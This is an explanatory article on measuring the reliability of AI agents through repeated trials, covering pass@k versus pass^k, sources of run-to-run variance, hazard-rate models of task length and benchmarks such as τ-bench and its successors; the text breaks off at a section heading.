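# Measuring AI agent reliability at high success thresholds

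## What it means for an agent to be reliable

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. Its reliability is how far people can count on it to do a task properly every time. An agent that is able to do a task may still fail at it often. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave a strong agent ten attempts at each of a set of ordinary desktop-computer tasks. It completed about 78 percent of the tasks at least once, but only about 36 percent all ten times.

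### Agents, tasks and trials

In traditional AI, an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. *AI Agents That Matter* points out that even a thermostat meets this definition. Most current writing uses the word for systems built on language models, and the measures below apply to agents in this narrower sense.

The vocabulary of testing is fairly settled. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines a task as a single test with fixed inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. Many researchers call a trial a "run". Each trial starts afresh, with no memory of earlier ones, and its success depends on the state of the world at the end. If a booking agent writes that it has reserved a flight, the trial succeeds only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. The score measures the model together with its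 harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at the same task on another, partly because of sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token.

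An agent's results can vary between runs even at temperature zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software issues. At temperature zero, one agent solved 19.8 percent of the issues in its worst round and 25.2 percent in its best. Servers process many requests together and may add the same numbers in a different order, which alters the last digits of the probabilities and can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also reports that variation between runs of language-model reasoning persisted under fully deterministic token selection. Small differences grow in an agent because each action changes what the model reads next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to take quite different approaches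 to the same problem.

An agent's environment also varies between trials. A page may load slowly, or a server may run short of memory. Anthropic found that scores on a benchmark of command-line work differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous allotments of computing resources. Vague instructions also cause variation, because an agent may interpret them in different reasonable ways across trials while the grader accepts only one. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote their task descriptions to specify what success required, the share of tasks that an agent running GPT-5 completed in all three trials rose from 45 to 58 percent.

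The user's messages can also vary between trials. In tests of customer-service agents, a second language model usually plays the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that introduced pass^k, gives this simulated customer the same private instructions in every trial of a task but lets it word its messages differently. The agent therefore has a slightly different conversation each time, with the same correct result.

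An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested one GPT-5.5 agent on the same 375 tasks with seven different simulators, and its average score ranged from 64 to 80 percent. They ran each task once per simulator, so luck accounts for some of that range, but it is much wider than the 2 to 6 points that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between identical rounds on their coding tasks. Real customers probably vary more than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators more uniform and more cooperative, so an agent may be less consistent with real customers than with simulated ones.

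### The measures in plain words

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (the same as pass^1) | The average share of single trials that succeed | An agent that gets 60 of 100 trials right has a pass@1 of 60 percent |
| pass@k | The chance that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks | With a pass@10 of 95 percent, ten attempts nearly always include a good one |
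| pass^k ("pass hat k") | The chance that all k trials at a task succeed, averaged over tasks | With a pass^10 of 20 percent, ten attempts at a task seldom go by without a failure |
| Consistency | How far repeated trials at the same task end alike, in success or in failure | An agent that fails a task ten times out of ten is perfectly consistent on it |
| Nines | The number of leading nines in a success rate | 99.9 percent is three nines, or one failure in a thousand |
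| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which an agent's predicted success rate equals a stated threshold | With an 80% horizon of one hour, the prediction for hour-long tasks is four successes in five |

The same agent can score high or low depending on k and on whether the metric requires at least one success in k trials or success in all of them. Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, describes a hypothetical flight-rebooking agent that handles 70 percent of requests correctly. Its pass@3 is 97 percent and its pass^3 is 34 percent. The gap can be wider in real results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of business workflows with 507 tasks and 20 trials per task. The model Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9 percent of the tasks and all 20 times on 17.6 percent.

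The right metric depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer with automatic tests can have an agent write ten versions of a function and keep one that passes, so one success in ten is enough. When a customer asks an agent for a refund, nothing filters out a bad attempt before the money moves, so every attempt has to work. For a single customer, the chance that matters is pass@1. But the company receives much the same request day after day and needs to know whether the agent gets it right every time, which is what pass^k measures.

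Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k on roughly these grounds, leaving pass@k for work such as code generation, where tests can verify a solution. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, is more critical of pass@k in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. He notes that a six-sided die that "passes" on a six has a pass@10 of 83 percent, and that a large enough k makes almost anything look good. He still accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, the checker is dependable and no person is in the loop. This exception matters because an agent that often fails can be part of a dependable system if a checker catches the failures before they do harm.

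Time horizons, by contrast, are estimated from many tasks of different lengths. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines the horizon by how long human experts take to complete a task, so a one-hour horizon does not measure how long the agent itself runs. METR publishes horizons at 50 and 80 percent success. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how the fitted curve relating success rate to task length also gives a horizon for any other success rate. The horizon is shorter at higher success rates.

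### Four things people call reliability

People use the one word for at least four properties, and an agent can have any of them without the rest.

The pass^k metric measures success on repeated attempts at the same task. It differs from consistency, which ignores whether the repeated result is good. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives its top score for outcome consistency both to an agent that always fails a task and to one that always succeeds. This makes some sense, because an operator can plan around a task that an agent always fails.

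Breadth is an agent's success across different tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of hour-long tasks. It might always solve 80% of them and never solve the rest, or it might have an 80% chance of solving each one. Its 80% horizon would be the same in both cases, although they call for very different precautions. Breadth is also hard to test at high success rates, because the test may not include the kinds of tasks the agent would fail. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

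Over a long chain of steps, errors accumulate within a single trial. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100 and nothing catches its errors, it will finish a hundred-step task a little more than a third of the time. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal mistake per unit of task length, given that none has happened yet. *ARIA* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to test the screens and menus in cars, reports five runs each of six test scenarios. Scenarios of one to three navigation steps ended the same way every time. Those of more than seven steps varied because some runs broke down before reaching a verdict, not because they reached contradictory verdicts. This pattern is consistent with accumulating errors, though six scenarios are very few.

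These properties are easy to confuse. Schmid reads a pass^3 of 34 percent as the chance of getting through three customers' requests in a row, but those would be different tasks. Brooker recommends pass^k partly because users want every step of a job to work, which is a property of chains. The calculations give the same result only if each request or step has the same chance of success and failures are independent, and neither assumption is safe for agents.

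Reliability also depends on limiting the damage from failures, which none of the measures in the table capture. An agent that succeeds 99.99% of the time may be unusable if it fails by deleting the customer database, while one that fails one time in ten by returning an error message is only a nuisance. Rabanser and colleagues, who borrow their categories from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, score the harm from failures separately from their overall reliability average, because an average would hide rare catastrophes. They also measure whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent that can recognise its own likely failures can hand those cases to a person.

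### Where nines come from

Engineers who run services that are supposed never to stop commonly measure availability in nines. A service with three nines is available 99.9 percent of the time and may be down for about 8.8 hours a year. Four nines allow about 53 minutes, and five nines allow a little over five minutes. Each further nine cuts the permitted downtime to a tenth, but the cost can rise much faster than the benefit. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a guide to running large online services, warns that one more increment of reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the one before. Google's engineers therefore aim to make a service only as reliable as its purpose requires.

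The time a system is in service and the share of its work it does correctly are different quantities, and telephone engineers set a separate target for each. *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (Toy, 1978) gives the targets for the Bell System's electronic telephone exchanges. An exchange could be out of service for no more than a few minutes a year (roughly five nines of availability) and could mishandle no more than 0.01 percent of calls (four nines of calls handled correctly).

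The distinction between uptime and reliability is even sharper for an agent. A customer-service agent can be online all year and still get a third of its cases wrong. An outage is obvious and ends when someone repairs the fault, but a refund sent to the wrong account looks complete until somebody complains, and the next refund carries the same risk. Google now measures availability by the share of requests that succeed instead of by time, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always running. By this measure, a service with 2.5 million requests a day and a 99.99% target can fail 250 of them and still meet the target. This is much closer to an agent's success rate, but a failed web request usually returns an error code, whereas someone has to check whether an agent's work is right. Failures also differ in severity. Google contrasts a contacts application that fails to show profile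 pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, and advises taking the whole service down in the second case.

### Tools under direction and agents left alone

How many nines an agent needs depends on how closely people oversee its work. Agents range from tool-like systems, which do a narrow task predictably under a person's direction, to unattended ones, whose work nobody checks before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. They note that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reviews the code before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it runs unattended.

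High-threshold measures can be read as favouring tool-like systems or as preparing agents for unattended operation. A developer can raise pass^k by narrowing the task, fixing the procedure and giving the agent fewer choices, all of which make the product more like a tool. But a person who reviews every result can already catch many of the failures that lower pass^k. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% or 99.99% is most useful to an operator who intends to stop reviewing results, and a high score gives that operator a reason to do so.

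## Theory: what repetition and length do to a success rate

An agent's success rate falls when it has to succeed at a task repeatedly or when the task gets longer. The simplest theory multiplies the probabilities in both cases. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success has a 64 percent chance of succeeding twice in a row, and one that gets each step right 80 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of getting through two steps. Real agents' success rates differ from these products, mainly because tasks vary in difficulty and agents can sometimes repair their mistakes.

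### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of trials

Suppose a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. The usual estimates for that task are:

- pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, and k cannot exceed n. The benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks.

C(c,k)/C(n,k) is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain no failure. It is an unbiased estimate of p^k, meaning that it is right on average, provided that runs of the same task are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p (Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Any one group then contains no failure with probability p^k, so the expected share is also p^k.

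With 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 8, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials contains all successes, so the unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 2.2 percent. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power instead gives 0.8^8, or 16.8 percent. This method assumes that the agent's true success rate is exactly 80 percent, which ten trials cannot establish. It also tends to give estimates that are too high. If the true rate is 80 percent, the average estimate from ten trials is 28.7 percent, because a lucky ten out of ten counts as 100 percent and bad luck cannot push the estimate below zero.

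The unbiased formula's estimates average 16.8 percent in that situation, but individual estimates vary widely. The formula gives 100 percent when all ten trials succeed (11 percent of the time), 20 percent after nine successes (27 percent of the time), 2.2 percent after eight (30 percent of the time) and zero after seven or fewer (32 percent of the time). The standard deviation is 30 percentage points for one task and falls to 3 points for the average over 100 such tasks. The formula therefore works for a benchmark average, but its result for a single task is not very informative.

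Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, use the same example of 8 successes in 10 and take the 2.2 percent as the chance that eight users in a row will be well served. This treats a very noisy estimate as a forecast. In their own tests, they ran a customer-service agent 16 times on a refund-eligibility task with each of several simulated personalities. Fifteen successes gave a pass^8 of 50 percent and fourteen gave 23 percent, so one extra failure cut the score by more than half.

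Someone who needs a forecast for one task can use a Bayesian estimate instead. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure, averaged over the success rates that are plausible given the results. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, 8 successes in 10 give a 17 percent chance of eight more in a row, which is close to 16.8 percent only by coincidence. After 10 successes in 10, the chance of eight more is 58 percent by this method and 100 percent by both of the other calculations.

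Pass^k also needs to be computed separately for each task before averaging, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does for pass@k. If an agent succeeds in all ten trials of one task and fails all ten of another, computing pass^8 by task and then averaging gives 50 percent. Pooling the 20 trials first gives 0.04 percent, because it mixes successes on one task with failures on the other.

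### Why uneven tasks raise pass^k

Agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. The three agents below all succeed on 60 percent of single trials.

| Success rates on the tasks | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^8 | pass^k as k grows without limit | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 60% | 36% | 1.7% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 90% on half the tasks, 30% on the other half | 60% | 45% | 21.5% | 0% | 97.1% |
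| 100% on six tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first agent has the lowest pass^8 that an average of 60 percent allows. To see why, write m for the average success rate and p for the rate on one task. The curve of p^k bends upward, so it never drops below its tangent at m:

p^k ≥ m^k + k·m^(k−1)·(p − m)

The last term averages to zero over all tasks because p − m does, so pass^k ≥ m^k, where m is pass^1. For k of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if every task has the same success rate. Pass^k is also never more than pass^1, because p^k is never more than p.

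For k = 2, the gap between pass^2 and m^2 equals the variance of the success rates across tasks. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) prove that pass^k is at least m^k for any k, and suggest using the gap as a quick check. If the gap is large, testers should not treat the trials as draws from one fixed success rate. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the formula pass^k = p^k for independent trials of a single task, where it is correct. If p is instead a benchmark's average score, the formula gives only the lowest possible value of pass^k.

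As k grows, p^k shrinks toward zero for any p below 1 and stays at 1 if p is exactly 1, so pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the agent never fails. This can happen slowly. If an agent succeeds at a task 99.9 percent of the time, it still has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding a hundred times in a row, even though that task contributes nothing to the limit.

Real results look much more like the uneven agents in the table than the even one. The agent that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested completed about 36 percent of its desktop tasks in all ten attempts and failed about 22 percent in all ten. If every task had the same success rate, that rate would have to be about 90 percent to produce the first figure, and practically no task would fail ten times running. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, reports an extreme case in which GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled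 its pass@3 on one group of tasks, which means that it solved each task either all three times or not at all.

METR's data show the same pattern on software tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) measured how often all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome. If the chance of success depended only on the agent and the length of the task, this would happen in about 60 percent of cases, but it happened in 83 percent. Their model therefore gives each agent-task pair its own success rate and uses a parameter ρ for the correlation between runs. In a model of this kind, pass^2 equals m^2 + ρ·m·(1 − m), where m is the average success rate. With an m of 60 percent and, for illustration, a ρ of 0.5, pass^8 is 29 percent, compared with 1.7 percent when ρ is 0.

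The inequality holds for true success rates, but estimates from a few trials can violate it. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) ran each task twice in each condition and reports a pass^1 of 87.5 percent and a pass^2 of 75 percent for travel booking. Under the inequality, pass^2 should be at least the square of 87.5 percent, which is 76.6 percent. The estimate fell below that minimum because no task failed both times, which is quite likely with so few runs.

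### When trials share the same luck

When tasks vary in difficulty, trials look correlated, because a success on the first trial suggests that the task is easy and that the second trial will succeed too. Trials of the same task can also be linked directly, for instance if they run on the same server or depend on the same outside service.

Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but a service it needs is down one day in ten. If a tester runs ten trials on one day, the chance that all ten succeed is 90 percent. If the tester spreads them over ten days, the chance falls to 35 percent. The agent and its average success rate are the same in both cases. Running trials together can therefore make an agent look more dependable than it will be over weeks of use, and no formula based on counts of successes can correct for this.

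Zhao looked for this effect in METR's data by comparing runs that started close together with runs from separate batches. The extra correlation within batches was about zero in both data releases. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because in simulations the test usually missed an extra correlation of 0.1.

### Chains of steps

If a task needs ten steps in a row and the agent gets each one right 90 percent of the time, its chance of completing the task is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. To complete such tasks 90 percent of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99 percent of the time.

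This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, equally hard and all necessary, and that the agent cannot recover from an error. If the steps are unequal, the chain's success rate is slightly lower for the same average. For example, if five steps always succeed and five each succeed 80 percent of the time, the average is 90 percent per step, but the chain succeeds 33 percent of the time. Unevenness across tasks has the opposite effect and raises pass^k. The effects differ because every run of the chain has to get through the weak steps.

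Dependence between steps can make an agent more likely to complete the chain. Suppose the agent understands the task and gets every step right in half of its runs, and gets each step right 80 percent of the time in the other half. Its success rate at the first step is 90 percent, as before, but it completes the chain 55 percent of the time because the errors are concentrated in runs that would probably fail anyway.

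Recovery from errors usually matters more. The next table keeps the ten steps at 90 percent and adds a check after each one, and a retry whenever the check finds an error. It assumes that the check never rejects correct work and that, except in the last row, each retry has the same 90 percent chance of success as the first attempt.

| Arrangement | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
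| No check | 90% | 35% |
| Check catches every error, one retry | 99% | 90% |
| Check catches 80% of errors, one retry | 97.2% | 75% |
| Check catches 80% of errors, unlimited retries | 97.8% | 80% |
| Check catches every error, but the one retry works only half the time | 95% | 60% |

A second attempt brings most of the benefit. After that, the main obstacle is errors that the check misses, which further retries cannot fix. The last row matters for agents because their failures tend to recur. An agent that has misunderstood an instruction may well misunderstand it again.

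Checking after every step is also more efficient than checking only at the end. If an agent completes all ten steps before a perfect check of the result, and can start over up to twice, it succeeds 72 percent of the time and uses about 21 steps on average. With a perfect check after every step and one retry per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time and uses no more than about 11 steps on average. Neither method helps if the failed step has already done something irreversible, such as sending money.

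Gupta measured how often agents recovered from faults that the benchmark inserted into their tool calls, such as timeouts and rate-limit errors. A simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults. A more elaborate one that also wrote reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. If one step in ten met such a fault and nothing else went wrong, a ten-step chain would succeed 35 percent of the time without recovery, 82 percent with the first agent's recovery rate, and 72 percent with the second's. Agents probably recover less often from their own mistakes, because a mistake such as a wrong account number may not produce an error message the way a timeout does.

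An agent that can go back and try again does not take a fixed number of steps, so a simple product no longer describes its success rate. Tran-Truong and Le model such an agent as moving between states like planning, calling a tool and retrying, until it reaches success or fatal failure. The simplest version has one working state. If each step has a 12 percent chance of completing the task and a 3 percent chance of ruining it, and the agent otherwise continues, it eventually succeeds 12/(12 + 3), or 80 percent, of the time. The success rate depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities, and a run that has already lasted a long time is no more likely to fail than a new one. Tran-Truong and Le checked their method on simulated traces, where its predictions were within about 5 percentage points of the held-out data. They leave tests on raw agent benchmark records to later work.

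### Ord's half-life model

If a task consists of a great many small steps, each with the same small risk of a fatal error, the chain becomes a smooth curve. In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that this curve explains METR's results, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. The model has a constant hazard rate λ, and the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t is:

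S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/T50)

T50, the 50% horizon, equals ln 2/λ, which is also the formula for the half-life in radioactive decay. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

Ord's model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two days' work, even if the second day is no harder than the first. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In the model, the time horizon at any success rate p is T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where T50 is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

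METR had fitted a logistic curve, which has two parameters, to results from 170 tasks. Ord drew exponential curves, which have one parameter, over the plots for six agents and informally judged that they fit about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50 percent success and 15 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of 0.25. The exponential model predicts 0.32. Ord thought the difference was within the margin of error and preferred the exponential because it was simpler, but called for a formal statistical comparison.

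Human success rates did not fit the constant-hazard model. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20 percent of the time on twelve-hour tasks. The Forethought essay gives the model's prediction for twelve hours as 6.25 percent, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. Under a constant hazard rate, each doubling squares the success rate, so the correct prediction is about 0.4 percent and the gap is much larger than the essay suggests. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier errors, or that the curve may combine people of different ability. A mixture of strong and weak performers declines more slowly than an exponential even if each person has a constant hazard rate, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the strong performers.

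### Is the hazard rate constant?

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ). Here s sets the time scale and κ, the shape parameter, determines how the hazard changes during a task. A κ of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a κ below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that κ was significantly below 1 for every model, with values around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. Newer agents had lower hazards overall but similar values of κ.

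Replacing the constant-hazard model with a Weibull matters most at high success rates. With a κ of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 under constant hazard. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the Weibull does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, and he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

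Even a perfect fit would not show that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but an agent's half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 50 percent at about 45 minutes but doesn't reach 25 percent until four hours. With a single constant hazard and the same 50 percent point, it would reach 25 percent at about 90 minutes. The hazard seems to decline because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind. Ord acknowledged this possibility in a footnote to the original essay.

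Zhao proves a formal version of the objection. When a Weibull curve is fitted to tasks of different lengths, the fitted shape κ is only a minimum for the shape within each task, so a fitted κ of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and varied the difficulty between tasks, and the fitted κ was 0.53. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) takes a similar view of horizons fitted to mathematical puzzles, treating the curve as a convenient summary of success against difficulty and making no claim about how a model's reasoning breaks down.

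Repeated runs help show whether the hazard within a task is constant, falling or rising. In Zhao's model, if the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the hazard falls during the task, the equivalent single task is more than twice as long, and if the hazard rises, it is less than twice as long. Requiring four successes out of four should therefore cut the 50% horizon to a quarter under a constant hazard. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon fell by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4, which suggests a rising hazard.

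Zhao's own estimates mostly point the same way. In the newer of METR's two data releases, nine of the ten strongest models had results compatible only with a rising hazard. But none of the ten did when Zhao excluded tasks whose lengths METR had estimated rather than measured by timing people. So there is stronger evidence against a falling hazard than for a rising one.

All of these methods assume that a long task starts out as hard as a short one, but there are reasons to doubt this. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI models, although a constant hazard per minute would make the longest 15 times as risky as the shortest. The time a task takes a human is therefore a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to fail.

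Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, received the same problems in a 24-step and a 48-step version with identical first halves. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued. Three further experiments also found lower success on the early steps of longer tasks. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These were small models working without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents, but a model can evidently do worse on the early steps of a task just because the task is longer.

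The hazard rate therefore depends partly on how someone sets up the work. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. An agent's operator could split a long job in the same way, if a person or program can verify the result at each break.

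## Benchmarks that run the same task many times

The most direct way to measure an agent's consistency is to give it the same task several times under the same conditions and count the successes. τ-bench introduced this method for customer-service agents in June 2024. Researchers have since applied it to coding, web research and document work, and found that the result of a single run can be very misleading.

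### How τ-bench works

Yao and colleagues built two simulated businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each has a database, tools for reading or changing it, and a written policy that the agent receives with its instructions. The shop's policy, for example, lets the agent exchange items in a delivered order only once. If the agent exchanges one item before learning that the customer wants to exchange two, it cannot exchange the other.

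A language model plays the customer. In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these requests, the customer wants whichever saves more money. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that the shop's policy permits exactly one final state of the database. However the conversation goes, a program compares the actual final state with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer any required facts, such as the amount saved. This grading is fast and objective, but it misses some policy violations. For example, an agent still passes if it makes the correct return without first asking the customer to confirm, which the policy requires.

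OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models in the original tests, succeeded in 61 percent of single trials on the shop tasks and 35 percent on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was under 25 percent, so after one success, the chance that the next seven trials of the same task would also succeed was at most about 40 percent. *Beyond pass@1*, discussed below, mistakenly reports this result as a pass@8 of 25 percent, but pass@8 can never be lower than pass@1.

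An agent with a 61 percent chance of success on every task would have a pass^8 of 0.61^8, or 1.9 percent. GPT-4o's much higher figure means it handled some tasks far more dependably than others. An agent that succeeded 97 percent of the time on three tasks in ten and 46 percent of the time on the rest would get about the same two scores as GPT-4o. Yao and colleagues also measured success rates task by task, running every shop task at least 40 times with another model, GPT-4-turbo, and found that they varied widely. They then checked whether they had made mistakes in the instructions for the tasks the model never completed.

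They also read 36 failed GPT-4o conversations from the shop. In just over half, the agent had filled in a tool's inputs wrongly or given the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it had chosen the wrong action under the policy, and in about a fifth, it had completed only part of the request. Removing the policy from the agent's instructions lowered its success rate from 61 to 57 percent in the shop and from 33 to 11 percent at the airline, where the rules are more arbitrary. Most of its successes in the shop apparently came from common sense, which is unreliable when a company's rules are unusual.

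### Later versions and their scores

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, June 2025) added tasks set at a telephone company, where customers have to do some of the work themselves. The agent can change a customer's account, but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. A program generates 2,285 possible tasks by combining small faults, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

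Barres and colleagues ran each task four times. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 74 percent of single trials on retail tasks, 56 percent on airline tasks and 34 percent on telecom tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about the same pass^1 on airline and telecom tasks, but its pass^k fell faster on telecom tasks as k rose. Because the averages were about equal, the faster fall means that failures were spread over more of the telecom tasks. Success also fell sharply with task length, and was close to zero for tasks that needed more than seven actions.

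Models now complete almost all of the telephone tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 percent and GPT-5.4 at 98.9 percent. The page doesn't list pass^k, but pass^k is at least pass^1 raised to the power k, so a pass^1 of 99.3 percent implies a pass^4 of at least 97 percent. Airline scores are lower. Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and its page on Google's models lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 82 percent on a cleaned version without those faults.

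Sierra, the customer-service software company that created τ-bench, released a third version in March 2026. The hardest new tasks are set at a simulated bank, where the agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 documents. Sierra's paper *τ-knowledge* reports an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls per task. The documents also describe some of the tools, so an agent that doesn't find the right page may not learn that it can take the required action. Searching was not the only difficulty, since the best pass^1 was only about 40 percent even when Sierra gave agents the relevant documents.

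| Tasks | Model and date of result | pass^1 | pass^k | pass^k if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | GPT-4o, June 2024 | 61% | under 25% (k = 8) | 1.9% |
| Bank | GPT-5.2, March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% (k = 4) | 0.4% |
| Bank | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% (k = 4) | 2.0% |
| Bank | Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026 | 51.3% | not published | 6.9% |

Between March and May, the best pass^1 score on the banking tasks rose by about half, while the best pass^4 score more than doubled. After succeeding on a first trial, GPT-5.2 succeeded on all of the next three about 36 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was therefore more consistent as well as more capable, though Sierra had also changed how the agents could search the documents.

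The December figure comes from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored within a point of Qwen3.8 Max, which is too close to rank them. The rise since May is probably real, but the scores are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a newer version of the bank tasks and better graders in August. It reported a slight increase in scores across the tests it had updated.

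Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench* (September 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, tests whether a model can build a customer-service agent from a company's records. Claude Opus 5, working alone, built agents that passed 23.9 percent of the hidden test tasks. The same class of model reached 82.2 percent when it worked with an engineer who knew the business well. One sentence of design advice closed some of the gap, raising one builder's score at the telephone company from 31 to 67 percent. These are average pass rates, so they don't directly measure how consistently the finished agents behave.

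### Who still publishes pass^k

Sierra reports both pass^1 and pass^4 for the bank tasks, while Artificial Analysis and LLM Stats show a single score per model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the bank tasks in its main index with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 tasks in business software. It runs each of those tasks once, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so pass^k can't be calculated for any k above 1.

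The same firm took the opposite approach in AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test it launched in August. It runs 80 tasks five times each, and its headline score is pass^5. Artificial Analysis explains that businesses need to be confident of getting the correct answer every time. But the test has its own leaderboard and doesn't count towards the main index, which is the ranking most readers see.

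Repeating tasks also multiplies the cost. Yao and colleagues paid about 61 cents for each GPT-4o conversation in the shop, including the cost of simulating the customer. At that price, running all 115 tasks once would have cost about $70, and running them eight times would have cost about $560.

The choice of metric can change which model comes first. CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, publishes both pass@1 and pass^3. In its baseline results, GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 68 percent to 67 on pass@1, but Claude leads by 58 to 53 on pass^3. The one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Claude's pass^3 lead comes from the ordinary tasks, 80 percent of which it completed in all three trials, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.2. Claude did worse than GPT-5.2 on the tasks that test for hallucination. A buyer would want these separate figures, since the average doesn't show which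 kind of work each model does reliably.

### How the simulated customer affects the score

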